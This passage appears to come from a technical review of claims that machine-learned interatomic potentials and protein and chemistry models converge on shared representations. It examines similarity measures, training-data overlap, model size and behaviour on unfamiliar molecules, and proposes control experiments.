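For models of matter, the main evidence of convergence comes from two plots by Edamadaka and colleagues. One uses crystals from OMat24 and shows each potential's energy error against its CKNNA with UMA Medium, the most accurate model on those crystals. The other uses 1,000 small molecules from QM9 and shows energy error against distance correlation with a conservative version of Orb V3, the most accurate model there. In both plots, potentials with lower errors are generally more similar to the reference model. Edamadaka and colleagues report no correlation coefficient or significance test for these trends.

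The errors needed a correction first, because the potentials had learned energies from different DFT set-ups. Edamadaka and colleagues calculated them for 1,000 structures in four steps:

1. Fit the DFT energies in the dataset with a simple formula that adds a fixed amount for each atom of a given element.
2. Subtract the formula's energies, leaving the part of each energy that depends on how the atoms are arranged.
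3. Fit a separate formula of the same kind to each potential's predictions, and subtract it.
4. Average the absolute difference between the two remainders.

Suppose one set-up gives every oxygen atom an energy 0.7 electronvolts lower than another does. Their energies for a crystal with four oxygen atoms per cell then differ by 2.8 electronvolts per cell, even if the set-ups agree about everything else. The separate formulas account for this difference, so it doesn't count as an error.

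The correction is sensible, but it also removes a potential's real errors when they are proportional to the number of atoms of an element. It cannot remove differences between set-ups that depend on how the atoms are arranged, so potentials trained with another set-up may still look less accurate on OMat24 than they are on data from their own set-up.

Most of the potentials fall into two groups by training data. Of the 34 entries, 15 list OMat24 among their training data, as does UMA Medium, and another 15 list only the older crystal datasets MPtrj and sAlex. Training on OMat24 should lower a model's error on OMat24 crystals. It should also make the model more similar to UMA Medium, since Edamadaka and colleagues found that potentials trained on the same crystals align most closely. Similarity could therefore fall as error rises across the two groups, even if accuracy had no effect on similarity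 within either group.

Edamadaka and colleagues report the same trend within model families, which is better evidence. Their example is EquiformerV2, whose larger versions have lower errors and representations closer to those of UMA Medium. These versions had the same training data, so differences in training data cannot explain the trend. However, they compare only three sizes for each set of training data.

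Some of the trend may also follow directly from accuracy. Two potentials with small errors must predict nearly the same energies, and their vectors come from just before the layers that calculate those energies. The parts of the vectors that determine energy should therefore become more alike as errors fall. Removing the directions that predict energy and recalculating the similarities would show whether the rest of the vectors also converge.

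### The reference model and the MACE-OFF exception

Measuring similarity to the single best model tends to give higher scores to models from the same family. On QM9, the best model is one of nine Orb V3 entries, and the other eight have nearly the same architecture. If several of those are also accurate, they could account for much of the link between accuracy and similarity. It would be fairer to average each potential's similarity to accurate models from other families.

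The two plots also use different reference models. This would not matter if all good potentials were approaching one representation, because any of the best models could then serve as the reference. Repeating the QM9 plot with UMA Medium as the reference and the OMat24 plot with Orb V3 would be an easy test of that.

MACE-OFF is the clearest exception to the trend. It predicts QM9 energies well but aligns only weakly with Orb V3, UMA and other accurate potentials. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that MACE-OFF has reached a local optimum that works for familiar molecules but does not generalise, while Orb V3 is close to a global optimum. They note that Orb V3 does substantially better on GMTKN55, a more varied set of molecular tests.

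The local-optimum explanation needs such outside evidence, because otherwise any accurate model that failed to align could be called a local optimum. The GMTKN55 result supports this explanation, but it is a single comparison. Training data could also explain the weak alignment, since MACE-OFF was trained only on molecules and the Orb V3 reference only on crystals. But the data cannot be the full explanation, because UMA was trained on both and MACE-OFF aligned weakly with UMA too. Whatever the cause, MACE-OFF shows that a potential can be accurate on a set of molecules without sharing the representation of the other accurate models.

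Edamadaka and colleagues did not calibrate the scores in either plot against chance. This is probably a smaller problem than in the vision and language studies, because Edamadaka and colleagues used one fixed layer from each model and the CKNNA trend remained after Gröger and colleagues calibrated it. Chance is more likely to affect the distance correlations on 1,000 molecules, but it could create a trend only if the vectors of more accurate models varied in more directions. Shuffling the molecules would show, with little compute, whether chance explains the trend.

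The scale of the crystal comparison is also uncertain, because Edamadaka and colleagues do not specify whether the CKNNA scores in the plot come from 1,000 structures or from their full sample of 50,000. With k = 25, each structure's nearest neighbours would make up 2.5 per cent of the smaller sample or 0.05 per cent of the larger one. Only the larger sample would show agreement at a finer scale than the broad neighbourhoods in the original vision and language test.

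### Size and accuracy

Larger potentials in a family are usually more accurate, so a trend with accuracy is easy to mistake for a trend with size. Four families in the 59-model study have small and large members that can be compared.

| Family | Parameters | What the comparison shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EquiformerV2 | 31, 87 and 154 million | Larger models are more accurate and closer to UMA Medium |
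| UMA | 147 million and 1.4 billion | Little, because the larger model is the reference |
| ESM-2 | 8, 150 and 650 million | No size trend reported |
| ESMC | 300 and 600 million | No size trend reported |

The EquiformerV2 models come closest to a controlled comparison, but their size and accuracy increase together. Other results suggest that size is not essential to convergence. The reference model on QM9 has 25.5 million parameters, while UMA Medium has about 55 times as many. Edamadaka and colleagues also stress that small and large models in the same family learn very similar representations, and they recommend small models as substitutes that need less compute. If small models are already so similar to large ones, increasing size within a family can add little further convergence.

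The published figures for the MACE models do not establish whether larger models converge further, because one parameter count looks like a copying error. The table of models lists MACE-MP Medium with 1,428,368 parameters, which is fewer than MACE-MP Small and exactly as many as MACE-OFF Medium.

Neither the 59-model study nor the atom-by-atom comparisons by Li and Walsh and by Chorna and colleagues are controlled studies of size. A controlled study would train one design at several sizes on the same structures, with several random starting points for each size. To separate size from accuracy, researchers could save copies of the large models early in training, when their errors match those of the finished small models. Accuracy would be the better explanation if these copies were as similar to the reference as the small models, but size would have an effect of its own if they were more similar.

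### Where protein models stop gaining

Protein sequence models cover a wider range of sizes, and tests of what information their vectors contain give some idea of where convergence might level off. Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, fitted linear predictors to the vectors from every layer of 13 models. The table gives the results from the best layer for four tasks, where 1 is a perfect score.

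| Model | Fold recognition | Melting temperature | Effect of mutations (GB1) | Fluorescent or not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESM-2, 8 million | 0.707 | 0.611 | 0.580 | 0.546 |
| ESM-2, 35 million | 0.787 | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| ESM-2, 150 million | 0.825 | 0.699 | 0.652 | 0.742 |
| ESM-2, 650 million | 0.851 | 0.761 | 0.718 | 0.815 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion | 0.854 | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.888 |
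| ESMC, 300 million | 0.846 | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.784 |
| ESMC, 600 million | 0.843 | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.837 |

Fold recognition hardly improves beyond 650 million parameters, even though larger ESM-2 models also have longer vectors, which give a linear predictor more features to use. Predictions of mutation effects and fluorescence still improve beyond that size. Training matters as well as size, since the smaller ESMC model predicts folds and melting temperature about as well as an ESM-2 model twice as large.

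Sequence models and structure models would most obviously have protein folds in common. If agreement between the two kinds of model depends on folds, it should rise steeply among small ESM-2 models and level off at around 650 million parameters, the size of the largest ESM-2 model in the 59-model study. Edamadaka and colleagues already have the vectors to check the rise, but testing the plateau would also require the 3-billion-parameter model.

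The extra layers in large protein models also seem to contribute less than one might expect. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 models from seven families. They skipped one layer at a time for some positions in a protein and measured how much the later layers changed at other positions. In ESM-2, skipping an early layer usually had a large effect, while skipping a late one often had little. This difference grew with model size, and in the 15-billion-parameter version, many layers in the second half could each be skipped with little effect on later ones. Neighbouring late layers also had similar representations, which suggests that they mostly refine a nearly complete prediction.

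This pattern is not universal. In ESM3, the least influential layers were mainly at the start of the network. In ProGen3, which activates only part of its network for each input, the contrast did not grow with size. Similarity between the layers of one model suggests that making a protein model deeper need not change its representation of a protein very much, but it does not show that different models are alike.

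The choice of layer could hide a size trend in proteins. Joeres and colleagues found that the last layer gave the best linear predictions in only 21 per cent of 186 combinations of model and task. For properties of whole proteins, performance typically peaked at an earlier layer and then declined, probably because the final layers specialise in predicting individual amino acids. Herbst and colleagues likewise found that the final layers of vision and language models never gave the highest overlap. The 59-model study uses only the last hidden layer, so larger protein models could be converging with structure models in their middle layers without any rise in the reported scores.

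## What happens on inputs unlike the training data

Most interatomic potentials are trained on crystals, so large molecules are a harder test for them. Edamadaka and colleagues compared how models represent familiar and unfamiliar inputs, using crystals from OMat24 as the familiar ones and molecules from OMol25 as the unfamiliar ones. They conclude that nearly all models "collapse onto a low-information representation" of the unfamiliar molecules. The models' representations are then similar because they all leave out the same information.

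| | Familiar crystals (OMat24) | Unfamiliar molecules (OMol25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak models | Differ from one another | Carry nearly the same information |
| Global agreement (information imbalance, distance correlation) | Lower | Higher |
| Local agreement (CKNNA) | Higher | Lower |
| Models group mainly by | Training data | Architecture |

The weak models each arrange crystals in their own flawed way, but they share an arrangement of molecules that lacks important details. Huh and colleagues adapted a line from *Anna Karenina* to say that each weak model is weak in its own way, but this fits only the failures on crystals.

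Both workshop abstracts, including the shorter one by Edamadaka and colleagues, state without qualification that models align more on unfamiliar structures. The preprint limits this claim to global agreement, which matters because local agreement is lower on those structures.

### Reading the information-imbalance plots

Each point in the plots represents a pair of models. One axis shows the information imbalance from model A to model B, which is low when inputs that are nearest neighbours in A are also close in B. The other shows the imbalance from B to A. Pairs with nearly the same information are at the bottom left, and unrelated pairs are at the top right. If one model contains all the information in the other and more, the point is far from the diagonal.

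The points for OMat24 spread towards the top right, while those for OMol25 cluster at the bottom left. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this clustering as a sign of "nearly identical information".

That description is too strong, because information imbalance can be close to 0 even when two models disagree about near neighbours. If, in a sample of 50,000 molecules, each molecule's nearest neighbour in model A is on average its 500th nearest in model B, the imbalance is 2 × 500/50,000, or 0.02, which puts the pair almost in the corner. But CKNNA counts only the 25 nearest neighbours, so it could still be very low, which means that global agreement can rise while local agreement falls.

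### How two models can agree and miss the chemistry

Imagine two models that register only a molecule's size and how many atoms of each element it has. Model A stores the numbers of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atoms. Model B stores the same numbers, doubled and in a different order.

| Molecule | Model A | Model B | Distance from ethanol in A | Distance from ethanol in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
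| Ethanol | (2, 6, 1) | (2, 4, 12) | 0 | 0 |
| Dimethyl ether | (2, 6, 1) | (2, 4, 12) | 0 | 0 |
| Methanol | (1, 4, 1) | (2, 2, 8) | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Propane | (3, 8, 0) | (0, 6, 16) | 2.4 | 4.9 |

Every distance in model B is twice the corresponding distance in model A, so CKA and distance correlation are both 1. But neither model can distinguish ethanol from dimethyl ether, and both place ethanol closer to the ether than to methanol, another alcohol.

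Models could agree less as they improve. If model A also learned to detect hydroxyl groups and model B learned to detect molecular shape, both would represent more chemistry, but some molecules would now have different nearest neighbours in the two models. High alignment is therefore a good sign only if the models also perform well on the same inputs, so Edamadaka and colleagues require both before they call a model foundational.

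### Did the representations really become poorer?

Information imbalance compares two models, so it can't measure how much chemistry either contains. The evidence that the shared representation is poor comes mainly from energy errors. Edamadaka and colleagues plotted how one conservative Orb V3 model, trained on OMat24, represented 150,000 structures from each dataset. The molecules formed a separate cluster with larger errors.

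Some of that error could come from the labels, because OMol25 energies come from a more elaborate kind of DFT than Orb V3's training data does. Edamadaka and colleagues corrected for such differences in their accuracy rankings, but they don't say whether they did so in this plot. The plot also shows only one model, so it is weak evidence for the claim that almost all models perform poorly on OMol25.

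The make-up of OMol25 could produce the same pattern without any collapse. The dataset is so varied that even a fairly crude model should separate its main kinds of molecule. Suppose 50,000 structures fall into ten equal groups, and two models both separate the groups but arrange the molecules within them in unrelated ways. A molecule's nearest neighbour in model A is then a random member of its group in model B, with an average rank of about 2,500. The information imbalance is 0.1, while mKNN with 25 neighbours is only about 0.005. Two excellent models that differ in how they arrange molecules within the groups would get the same scores as two poor ones.

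The intrinsic dimension is also evidence against a literal collapse. The vectors for molecules in OMol25 had an intrinsic dimension of about 10, as did those for crystals in OMat24. The molecular vectors could still contain little beyond composition, because the proportions of many elements can vary along many dimensions.

### Familiar to some models, blurred for all

OMol25 resembles some models' training data. Both versions of UMA trained on it, and Edamadaka and colleagues used UMA's setting for molecules when they computed its representations. MACE-OFF trained on organic molecules from another dataset. Most of the potentials did not train on OMat24 itself, but nearly all of them trained on crystals of some kind, so the contrast between crystals and molecules is still reasonable.

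UMA could be used to test whether unfamiliarity explains the collapse. If the other potentials lack information about these molecules because they never trained on them, UMA should contain what they contain and more. The imbalance from UMA to the others would then be low and the imbalance in the opposite direction higher, placing those pairs away from the diagonal. If UMA were in the bottom-left cluster with the other potentials, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation for the cluster. Edamadaka and colleagues do not discuss UMA separately here.

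Averaging over atoms may also discard more information on OMol25. If the vectors for atoms of one element vary independently with their surroundings, the effect of this variation on a molecule's average shrinks with the square root of the number of atoms, to a third for 9 atoms and a tenth for 100. Large differences in composition, such as between a peptide and a metal complex, remain after averaging. For large molecules, the average could therefore reflect mostly composition even if the atom vectors were detailed.

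Averaging over atoms can make different structures look alike even on familiar inputs. For example, two forms of titanium dioxide had nearly identical averages. Repeating the OMol25 comparison with the representations of single atoms would show whether the collapse happens inside the networks or comes from averaging.

### A composition-only control

The composition baseline that would help on QM9 would also provide a direct test here. Researchers could represent each structure by its element shares and take three steps:

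1. Calculate the information imbalance between this list of shares and every potential, in both directions and on both datasets. If a potential has collapsed to composition on OMol25, the list should predict the potential's neighbours well there and less well on OMat24.
2. Subtract from each potential's vectors whatever a linear fit to composition can predict, as Steier did for QM9, and recalculate the agreement between potentials. If most of it disappears on OMol25, composition was the main thing the models had in common.
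3. Compare the potentials only on structures with the same formula, as suggested for the language models.

A second version of the control could add the number of atoms, to check for size effects that averaging has not removed. The control needs no new training and would show what the shared representation contains as well as how similar the models are.

### Grouping by architecture

Edamadaka and colleagues infer from the switch to grouping by architecture on OMol25 that inductive biases, the preferences built into a model's design, dominate when the training data provide no guidance. For instance, a network with built-in rotational symmetry applies it to any molecule, even an unfamiliar one, but patterns the network learned from crystals may not apply.

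Edamadaka and colleagues' own results on QM9 are a problem for this rule. They also describe QM9 as unfamiliar to the crystal-trained potentials, yet on QM9 the models that share training data "almost always learn identical information" and the others often differ greatly. The models therefore group by training data on QM9 but by architecture on OMol25, even though both sets of molecules are unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain this difference, which could come from the size and variety of the OMol25 molecules.

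Comparing the trained networks with untrained copies would help test this. If a trained MACE model's representations resembled those of a MACE model with random weights more closely on OMol25 than on OMat24, then the architecture would indeed have more influence on the representations of the unfamiliar molecules.

Tests of accuracy suggest that training data matters more than architecture. *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) tested potentials on cleavage energies, the energies needed to split crystals along a plane. Models trained on OMat24 had an R² above 0.88. An EquiformerV2 model trained on catalyst data had an R² of −2.56, much worse than guessing the average every time. The paper concludes that well-designed training data can matter ten times as much as architecture for generalisation to new kinds of structure.

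*Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure* (Loew, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested potentials from 0 to 150 gigapascals and similarly found that accuracy fell considerably as pressure rose. Further training on high-pressure structures made the models more robust, so their designs could represent compressed crystals given suitable data. *UniFFBench* (2025) compared models with experimental measurements and also found that errors depend on how well the training data represent a case.

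These findings don't directly contradict the grouping on OMol25, because accuracy and similarity are different properties. Architecture could determine which models make similar errors, while data could determine how large those errors are. But the findings do make it unlikely that better architecture alone would fix the failures. Edamadaka and colleagues also recommend more diverse data.

### Why a network might fall back on a constant

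Research on images and text offers a possible mechanism. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended to move towards a constant, often close to the best single answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a model trained to minimise squared error, that answer is the average of the training labels.

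Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and adds a fixed number, called a bias. The weights respond mainly to directions in which the training inputs varied. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two numbers, ignores the second and adds 1. Familiar inputs such as (3, 0.1) and (5, 0.2) give 7 and 11. Unfamiliar inputs such as (0.3, 4) and (0.1, −6) are farther apart, but they give 1.6 and 1.2, both close to the bias of 1. Over many layers, the signal from an unfamiliar input can fade until the biases largely determine the output.

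Kang and colleagues measured this fading in the later layers of image networks and proved a simplified version for a restricted class of networks. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which people design to fool a network.

In an interatomic potential, if the part of an atom's vector that depends on its surroundings faded but the part that depends on its element remained, the average over a molecule's atoms would depend only on the proportions of its elements. Two potentials could then arrange molecules in broadly similar ways even if their fixed vectors for carbon and oxygen differed.

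This is only a conjecture about potentials, since Kang and colleagues did not test any. A first test would be to check whether the vectors for OMol25 molecules are unusually short. This would require the original vectors, because Edamadaka and colleagues scaled each one so that its largest entry was 1, which hides any overall shrinkage.

Image networks also provide evidence against a general collapse. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared separately trained copies of four image networks on 17 sets of unfamiliar images. Early layers stayed closely aligned, but deeper layers diverged more as the images became less familiar. From this result, we would expect less agreement in the last hidden layer, which the 59-model study uses.

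One difference is that Kapoor and colleagues took each channel's value at the centre of the image in a given layer, instead of averaging over all positions. If averaging causes much of the agreement on OMol25, the two studies would be easier to reconcile.

### Copper and gold

Li and Walsh give a clear example of a collapsed representation accompanying wrong physics. They took pretrained MACE potentials that represented both copper and gold, and trained them further only on pairs of copper atoms. The vectors for gold collapsed towards the origin. Changing the shared weights to fit copper had damaged what the models had learned about gold, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

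According to the preprint by Li and Walsh, the altered model also got the energies wrong, predicting that two gold atoms repel each other when in fact they form a bond. Multi-head fine-tuning, which adapts a model to new data through a separate output while preserving the original one, kept the gold vectors near their old positions and the gold–gold energies correct.

This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of finished models, because the design stayed the same and only the further training differed. But it covers only one pair of elements, and the model had already learned about gold before the further training erased that knowledge. It also doesn't show that different models collapse in the same way. Researchers could test that by fine-tuning Orb V3 and MACE on the same copper data and comparing their gold vectors before and after. If the two models' gold vectors became more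 alike as their energy predictions for gold got worse, this would closely match the failure that Edamadaka and colleagues describe.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Chemists sometimes train several potentials and treat agreement between their predictions as a sign of accuracy. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this on carbon in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. They built ensembles of 100 networks in four ways, including varying the starting weights and resampling the training data. The training set contained diamond, graphite and graphene, mostly at moderate temperatures.

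The networks then predicted energies for crystals stretched or compressed far beyond the training range, as well as the crystals' vibrations. Disagreement within the ensembles often levelled off or fell as the errors grew. The networks had the same design and nearly the same data, so they could easily be wrong in the same way. This supports the idea that models can agree when they are wrong, although Kurniawan and colleagues compared predictions, not internal vectors.

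Distance from known structures might be a better warning. When Li and Walsh projected simulated crystals into their shared space, relaxed structures stayed mostly in the dense region of known materials. Structures at 300 kelvin moved towards sparser parts of the space, and those at 1,000 kelvin moved farther out, some well outside the region of known materials. The hot crystals' vectors therefore still differed from those of known materials, so the representations had not completely collapsed.

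An uncertainty estimate can flag a structure as unusual without indicating how large the error will be. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) lists results for MACE-MP-0 with three kinds of uncertainty estimate on seven test sets. For the version trained on MPtrj, 11 of the 21 correlations between uncertainty and error were negative. The highest, 0.40, came from a distance-based estimate that had a correlation of −0.32 on another test set.

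### Proteins unlike natural ones

Protein models show a related narrowing when they generate sequences. In *Pretrained protein language models choose between sequence novelty and structural completeness*, Subramanian, Martinez and Thomson (2025) generated about 100,000 short sequences with ProtGPT2, a model that writes proteins from left to right. They predicted the structures with ESMFold. At the standard settings, the sequences covered 668 of 1,579 known folds. At settings that favoured more unusual sequences, the number of folds fell sharply and a few bundles of helices dominated.

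That collapse is in one model's output, so it is only indirect evidence about representations. ESM-2's last-layer vectors for the sequences generated at the standard settings are more relevant. On a two-dimensional map of these vectors, some of ProtGPT2's sequences lay among natural proteins and others among random strings of amino acids. ESMFold predicted recognisable folds for many of the sequences that did not lie among natural ones. ESM-2 may therefore group unfamiliar sequences partly by how unnatural they look, even when their folds are ordinary. The evidence is weak because such maps distort distances and ESMFold relies on ESM-2 vectors.

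Designed proteins would allow a better test of whether sequence and structure models still agree far from natural proteins. Subramanian and colleagues assembled 122 designed proteins with experimentally determined structures to check ESMFold's accuracy. Researchers could give the sequences to ESM-2 and the backbones to ProteinMPNN, then check whether the proteins that each model places close together have similar folds. If the models agreed on neighbours whose folds differed, they would be failing in the same way as the two models that capture only element counts.

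## Shared databases as an explanation of convergence

Two models can represent a crystal similarly just because both trained on it. Models trained on different records can also become similar if those records overrepresent the same things, such as proteins from well-studied species, stable crystals or drug-like molecules. Models may also learn the same errors from energies calculated with the same approximation, or one model may learn from another's predictions. Any of these could raise a similarity score even if neither model had learned anything that holds outside its data.

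### Who trained on what

A few collections supply most of the training data in the 59-model study. The table gives the main groups.

| Models | Training data listed by Edamadaka and colleagues | Overlap or correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESM-2 | UniRef50 | Shared with the next two rows |
| ESMC | UniRef50 | The developers list two more databases |
| ESM3, ProstT5 | UniRef50, Protein Data Bank | Overlap with both sequence and structure models |
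| ESM-IF1, ProteinMPNN | Protein Data Bank | ESM-IF1 probably also used predicted structures |
| MACE-MP, one eSEN, four EquiformerV2 | MPtrj | Steps from Materials Project calculations |
| Orb V2, four Orb V3 | MPtrj, sAlex | sAlex is a subset of the Alexandria database |
| Other eSEN, EquiformerV2 and Orb V3 | OMat24, some with MPtrj and sAlex | OMat24 also builds on Alexandria |
| UMA | OMat24, OMol25 and three others | Covers both crystals and molecules |
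| MACE-OFF | SPICE | About two thirds of the original training set came from PubChem |
| MoLFormer, ChemBERTa, ChemGPT | PubChem, plus ZINC for MoLFormer | All three share PubChem |
| General language models | "Internet" | Nobody outside the developers can check the overlap |

OMat24 and sAlex are therefore not independent datasets. Readers who trace sAlex through the preprint's references will reach the wrong source, because Edamadaka and colleagues cite a 2018 library of molecular properties that is also called Alexandria.

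The entry for ESMC is wrong or at least incomplete. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*, the developers' account, lists the sources as 83 million clusters of similar sequences from UniRef, 372 million from MGnify and 2 billion from the Joint Genome Institute (JGI). Biohub's *ESMC 600M*, the official model card, gives the same figures. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, also list UniRef50 as the source for ESMC, but the developers are the better authority on what they used.

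UniRef makes up about 3 per cent of ESMC's data by number of clusters, but its share of the training was larger. Metagenomic sequences, which come from DNA in environmental samples, made up 64 per cent of the data for the first million steps and 37.5 per cent for the last half million. If everything else came from UniRef, it supplied about 45 per cent of the training. ESM-2 and ESMC share much less data than the table in the 59-model study suggests, so shared records are a weaker explanation for any agreement between them.

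Exact overlap is hard to measure even for ESM-2. According to NVIDIA's *UniProt Dataset*, the original split into training and test sequences is not available, so NVIDIA had to build a new one to repeat the training.

### Same crystals, different designs

Edamadaka and colleagues' clearest evidence that training data shapes representations comes from comparing two architectures for interatomic potentials, eSEN and EquiformerV2. On crystals from OMat24, eSEN models trained on OMat24 are more similar to EquiformerV2 models trained on OMat24 than to eSEN models trained on MPtrj. In their shorter workshop abstract, they call the training dataset, rather than architecture, the "dominant factor" shaping the representations. They found that architecture mattered more than training data only on unfamiliar molecules.

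The setup of the comparison favours shared data as the explanation in two ways. The test crystals come from the dataset that the matching models trained on, and Edamadaka and colleagues describe these structures as already seen. The two designs are also fairly similar, since both produce vectors that stay the same when a crystal rotates.

Replacing OMat24 with MPtrj also changes several things at once. OMat24 is far larger, includes distorted crystals and takes its energies from a different DFT set-up. The example shows that the choice of dataset matters, but not whether the crystals, their variety or their energies caused the effect.

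Among language models, the evidence points more towards architecture than shared data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found higher CKA among three models that process text from left to right than between any of them and FLAN-T5, whose encoder uses the text on both sides of each word. Architecture predicted CKA better than the data source or the organisation that trained the model. But mKNN did not separate FLAN-T5 from the other three, and the comparison involves only four models.

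### One design, four datasets

Chorna and colleagues compared four published MACE potentials rather than training their own. The potentials had roughly the same design but were trained on different data. One was trained on MPtrj, one on OMat24, and two on versions of a dataset called MatPES.

The mean global error was 0.31 between these models and 0.66 between four different designs, so a single linear map fails to explain about 10 per cent of the variance in the first case and 44 per cent in the second. This looks like evidence that architecture matters more than data, whereas Edamadaka and colleagues concluded the opposite.

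The four designs also had different training data, so comparing them does not show whether design or training data has more influence. Ranking the two would require the error between different designs trained on the same data. Chorna and colleagues analysed suitable models, a MACE model and several PET models all trained on OMat24, but compared each only with variants of its own design.

Some of the 0.31 may not come from the data either. Chorna and colleagues also compared two MACE models trained on OMat24. One had a single output, while the other had several, a somewhat modified network and further training on other datasets. The global errors between them were 0.32 and 0.35, as large as the average between models trained on different datasets. Without a comparison of two MACE models that differ only in their random starting weights, it is hard to tell how much of any error comes from the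 data.

How similar two models appear also depends on the measure. On organic structures, a linear map from MACE-MP, which was trained on crystals, reconstructed MACE-OFF's features with a global error of only 0.02, recovering more than 99.9 per cent of the variance. The reverse map had an error of 0.36, leaving 13 per cent unexplained. Yet the two models are far apart in Edamadaka and colleagues' tree, which is based on shared neighbours. The two studies could both be right if changing the dataset stretches a MACE representation enough to rearrange its neighbours but leaves most of the information recoverable by a linear map.

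### Well-studied species and repeated crystals

Models trained on entirely different records can still share a bias. Arcadia Science (2024), a biology company, points out that public protein databases grew without a plan for sampling the diversity of life. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, a review, reports that these databases over-represent model organisms, pathogens, sequences related to humans and protein families that are easy to test in the laboratory.

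*Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* reports that the models systematically assign higher likelihoods to sequences from certain species, regardless of the protein, and attributes this largely to species' unequal representation in the databases. According to Valence Labs' summary of the paper, species explains between 26 and 69 per cent of the variation in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for protein type.

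Those results concern the models' outputs, but their internal vectors also contain information about species. Joeres and colleagues fitted linear classifiers on these vectors to identify the species a protein came from. The best layer of each of their 13 models scored between 0.71 and 0.85, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This partly reflects real differences between species, not just bias. Proteins from heat-loving microbes, for example, have to be stable at high temperatures.

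Bigot and colleagues found one direction that dominates the representations of several protein models. They pooled the vectors of cellular proteins, viral proteins, shuffled sequences and random sequences, then looked for the direction of greatest variation. This direction, which they call the nativeness axis, ran from cellular proteins through viral proteins to the shuffled and random sequences. A sequence's position along it correlated closely with how badly the model predicted hidden residues. The axis accounted for 54 per cent of the variance in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, 67 per cent in ESM3 and 73 per cent in the 600-million-parameter ESMC. ProGen2 and EvoDiff, which have different training objectives, showed the same ordering.

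A single shared direction of this size could produce a high CKA by itself. Suppose one direction holds 73 per cent of the variance in one model and 54 per cent in another, and proteins' positions along it correlate at 0.9 between the models. If the remaining variance in each model is spread evenly over 50 directions unrelated to the other model, CKA is still about 0.8. The shared direction would raise neighbour scores much less, because the other 50 directions also affect which proteins are closest.

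The effect on real comparisons is probably smaller, because nonsense sequences lengthen the axis and the Protein Data Bank contains none. However, Bigot and colleagues found the same axis within individual groups of natural proteins.

The axis separating viral from cellular proteins may reflect sampling bias, since UniRef50 has about 119 clusters of cellular proteins for each viral one. As a control, Bigot and colleagues tested 1,723 cellular proteins released after ESMC, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. The median was 5.3 for the new proteins, 3.2 for older cellular proteins and 15.3 for viral ones. ESMC predicted the new proteins fairly well without having trained on them, so exposure to the exact records explains little of the gap between cellular and viral proteins. The new proteins may still resemble many that ESMC had seen, however. Bigot and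 colleagues attribute the axis to both the database imbalance and the different evolutionary pressures on viruses, but their control cannot separate the two.

Correcting for the bias can change how a model's size appears to affect its accuracy. Pugh, in *From Likelihood to Fitness*, corrected predictions of what mutations do for shared ancestry and uneven sampling. Accuracy on this task had stopped improving as protein models grew, but with the correction the largest became the most accurate. Large models apparently learn the make-up of the database, among other things, and two of them could become more alike by learning it equally well. Nobody seems to have tested this on representations. *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* likewise leaves to future work the question of whether the surplus of model organisms in UniRef50 affects the relationships that models learn.

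Sampling bias explains agreement among sequence models better than it explains agreement between sequence and structure models. ProteinMPNN was trained on the Protein Data Bank, which *A probabilistic view of protein stability, conformational specificity, and design* describes as biased towards sequences that crystallise. Sequence databases have a different bias, towards certain species, but the two overlap because structural biologists also favour proteins from humans and a few laboratory organisms.

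Materials datasets are repetitive. MPtrj, for example, contains successive steps of the same calculations, and neighbouring steps can have nearly identical crystals. Chorna and colleagues take PET-MAD's success at reconstructing the other potentials as a sign that a small, varied dataset can represent much larger ones. If so, the larger datasets are highly redundant, and two of them could share no records but still contain many near-copies of each other's crystals. Neither they nor Edamadaka and colleagues counted these near-copies.

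### The same approximate energies

*An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) calls DFT energies the "ground truth" for potentials. These energies depend on a functional, an approximate formula for part of the interaction between electrons. Edamadaka and colleagues list 30 of the 34 potentials in the 59-model study under a single functional, PBE, in one of two set-ups.

One known fault of PBE is that it almost entirely misses the weak attraction that holds the layers of graphite together. Two potentials that reproduce PBE faithfully will therefore make the same wrong prediction, that the layers barely attract each other.

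Better training strengthens this kind of agreement. Suppose PBE energies typically miss the experimental values by 100 millielectronvolts per atom, and two potentials each miss PBE by 20, independently of each other and of PBE's errors. The potentials' errors against experiment then have a correlation of 100²/(100² + 20²), or 0.96. If both potentials improve until they miss PBE by only 5, the correlation rises above 0.99. The potentials now agree more closely with each other and with PBE, which is the usual test of their accuracy, but they are hardly any closer to experiment.

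Labels also affect the internal features. Chorna and colleagues used two versions of MatPES that differ only in the functional, PBE in one and the newer r2SCAN in the other. The errors between the two MACE models trained on them were comparable to those between models trained on different structures. A new functional therefore seems to change the features about as much as a new dataset does, though this comparison again lacks a baseline pair of models that differ only in starting weights.

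UMA's dataset label allows a more direct comparison, because it can be changed while the atoms stay the same. Even with the same atoms, reconstructing the features of the other four settings from those of the OMat24 setting gave mean errors of 0.49 and 0.34, higher than between the separately trained MACE models. The settings represent different kinds of matter as well as different calculations, so this isn't evidence about functionals alone. The errors also depend on the model's design. In DPA-3.1, which attaches a separate output for each dataset to a shared network, local errors between five of the outputs were at most 0.14.

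Shared labels cannot explain every match. MoLFormer, the protein models and the general language models did not train on DFT energies at all.

### Models that learn from other models

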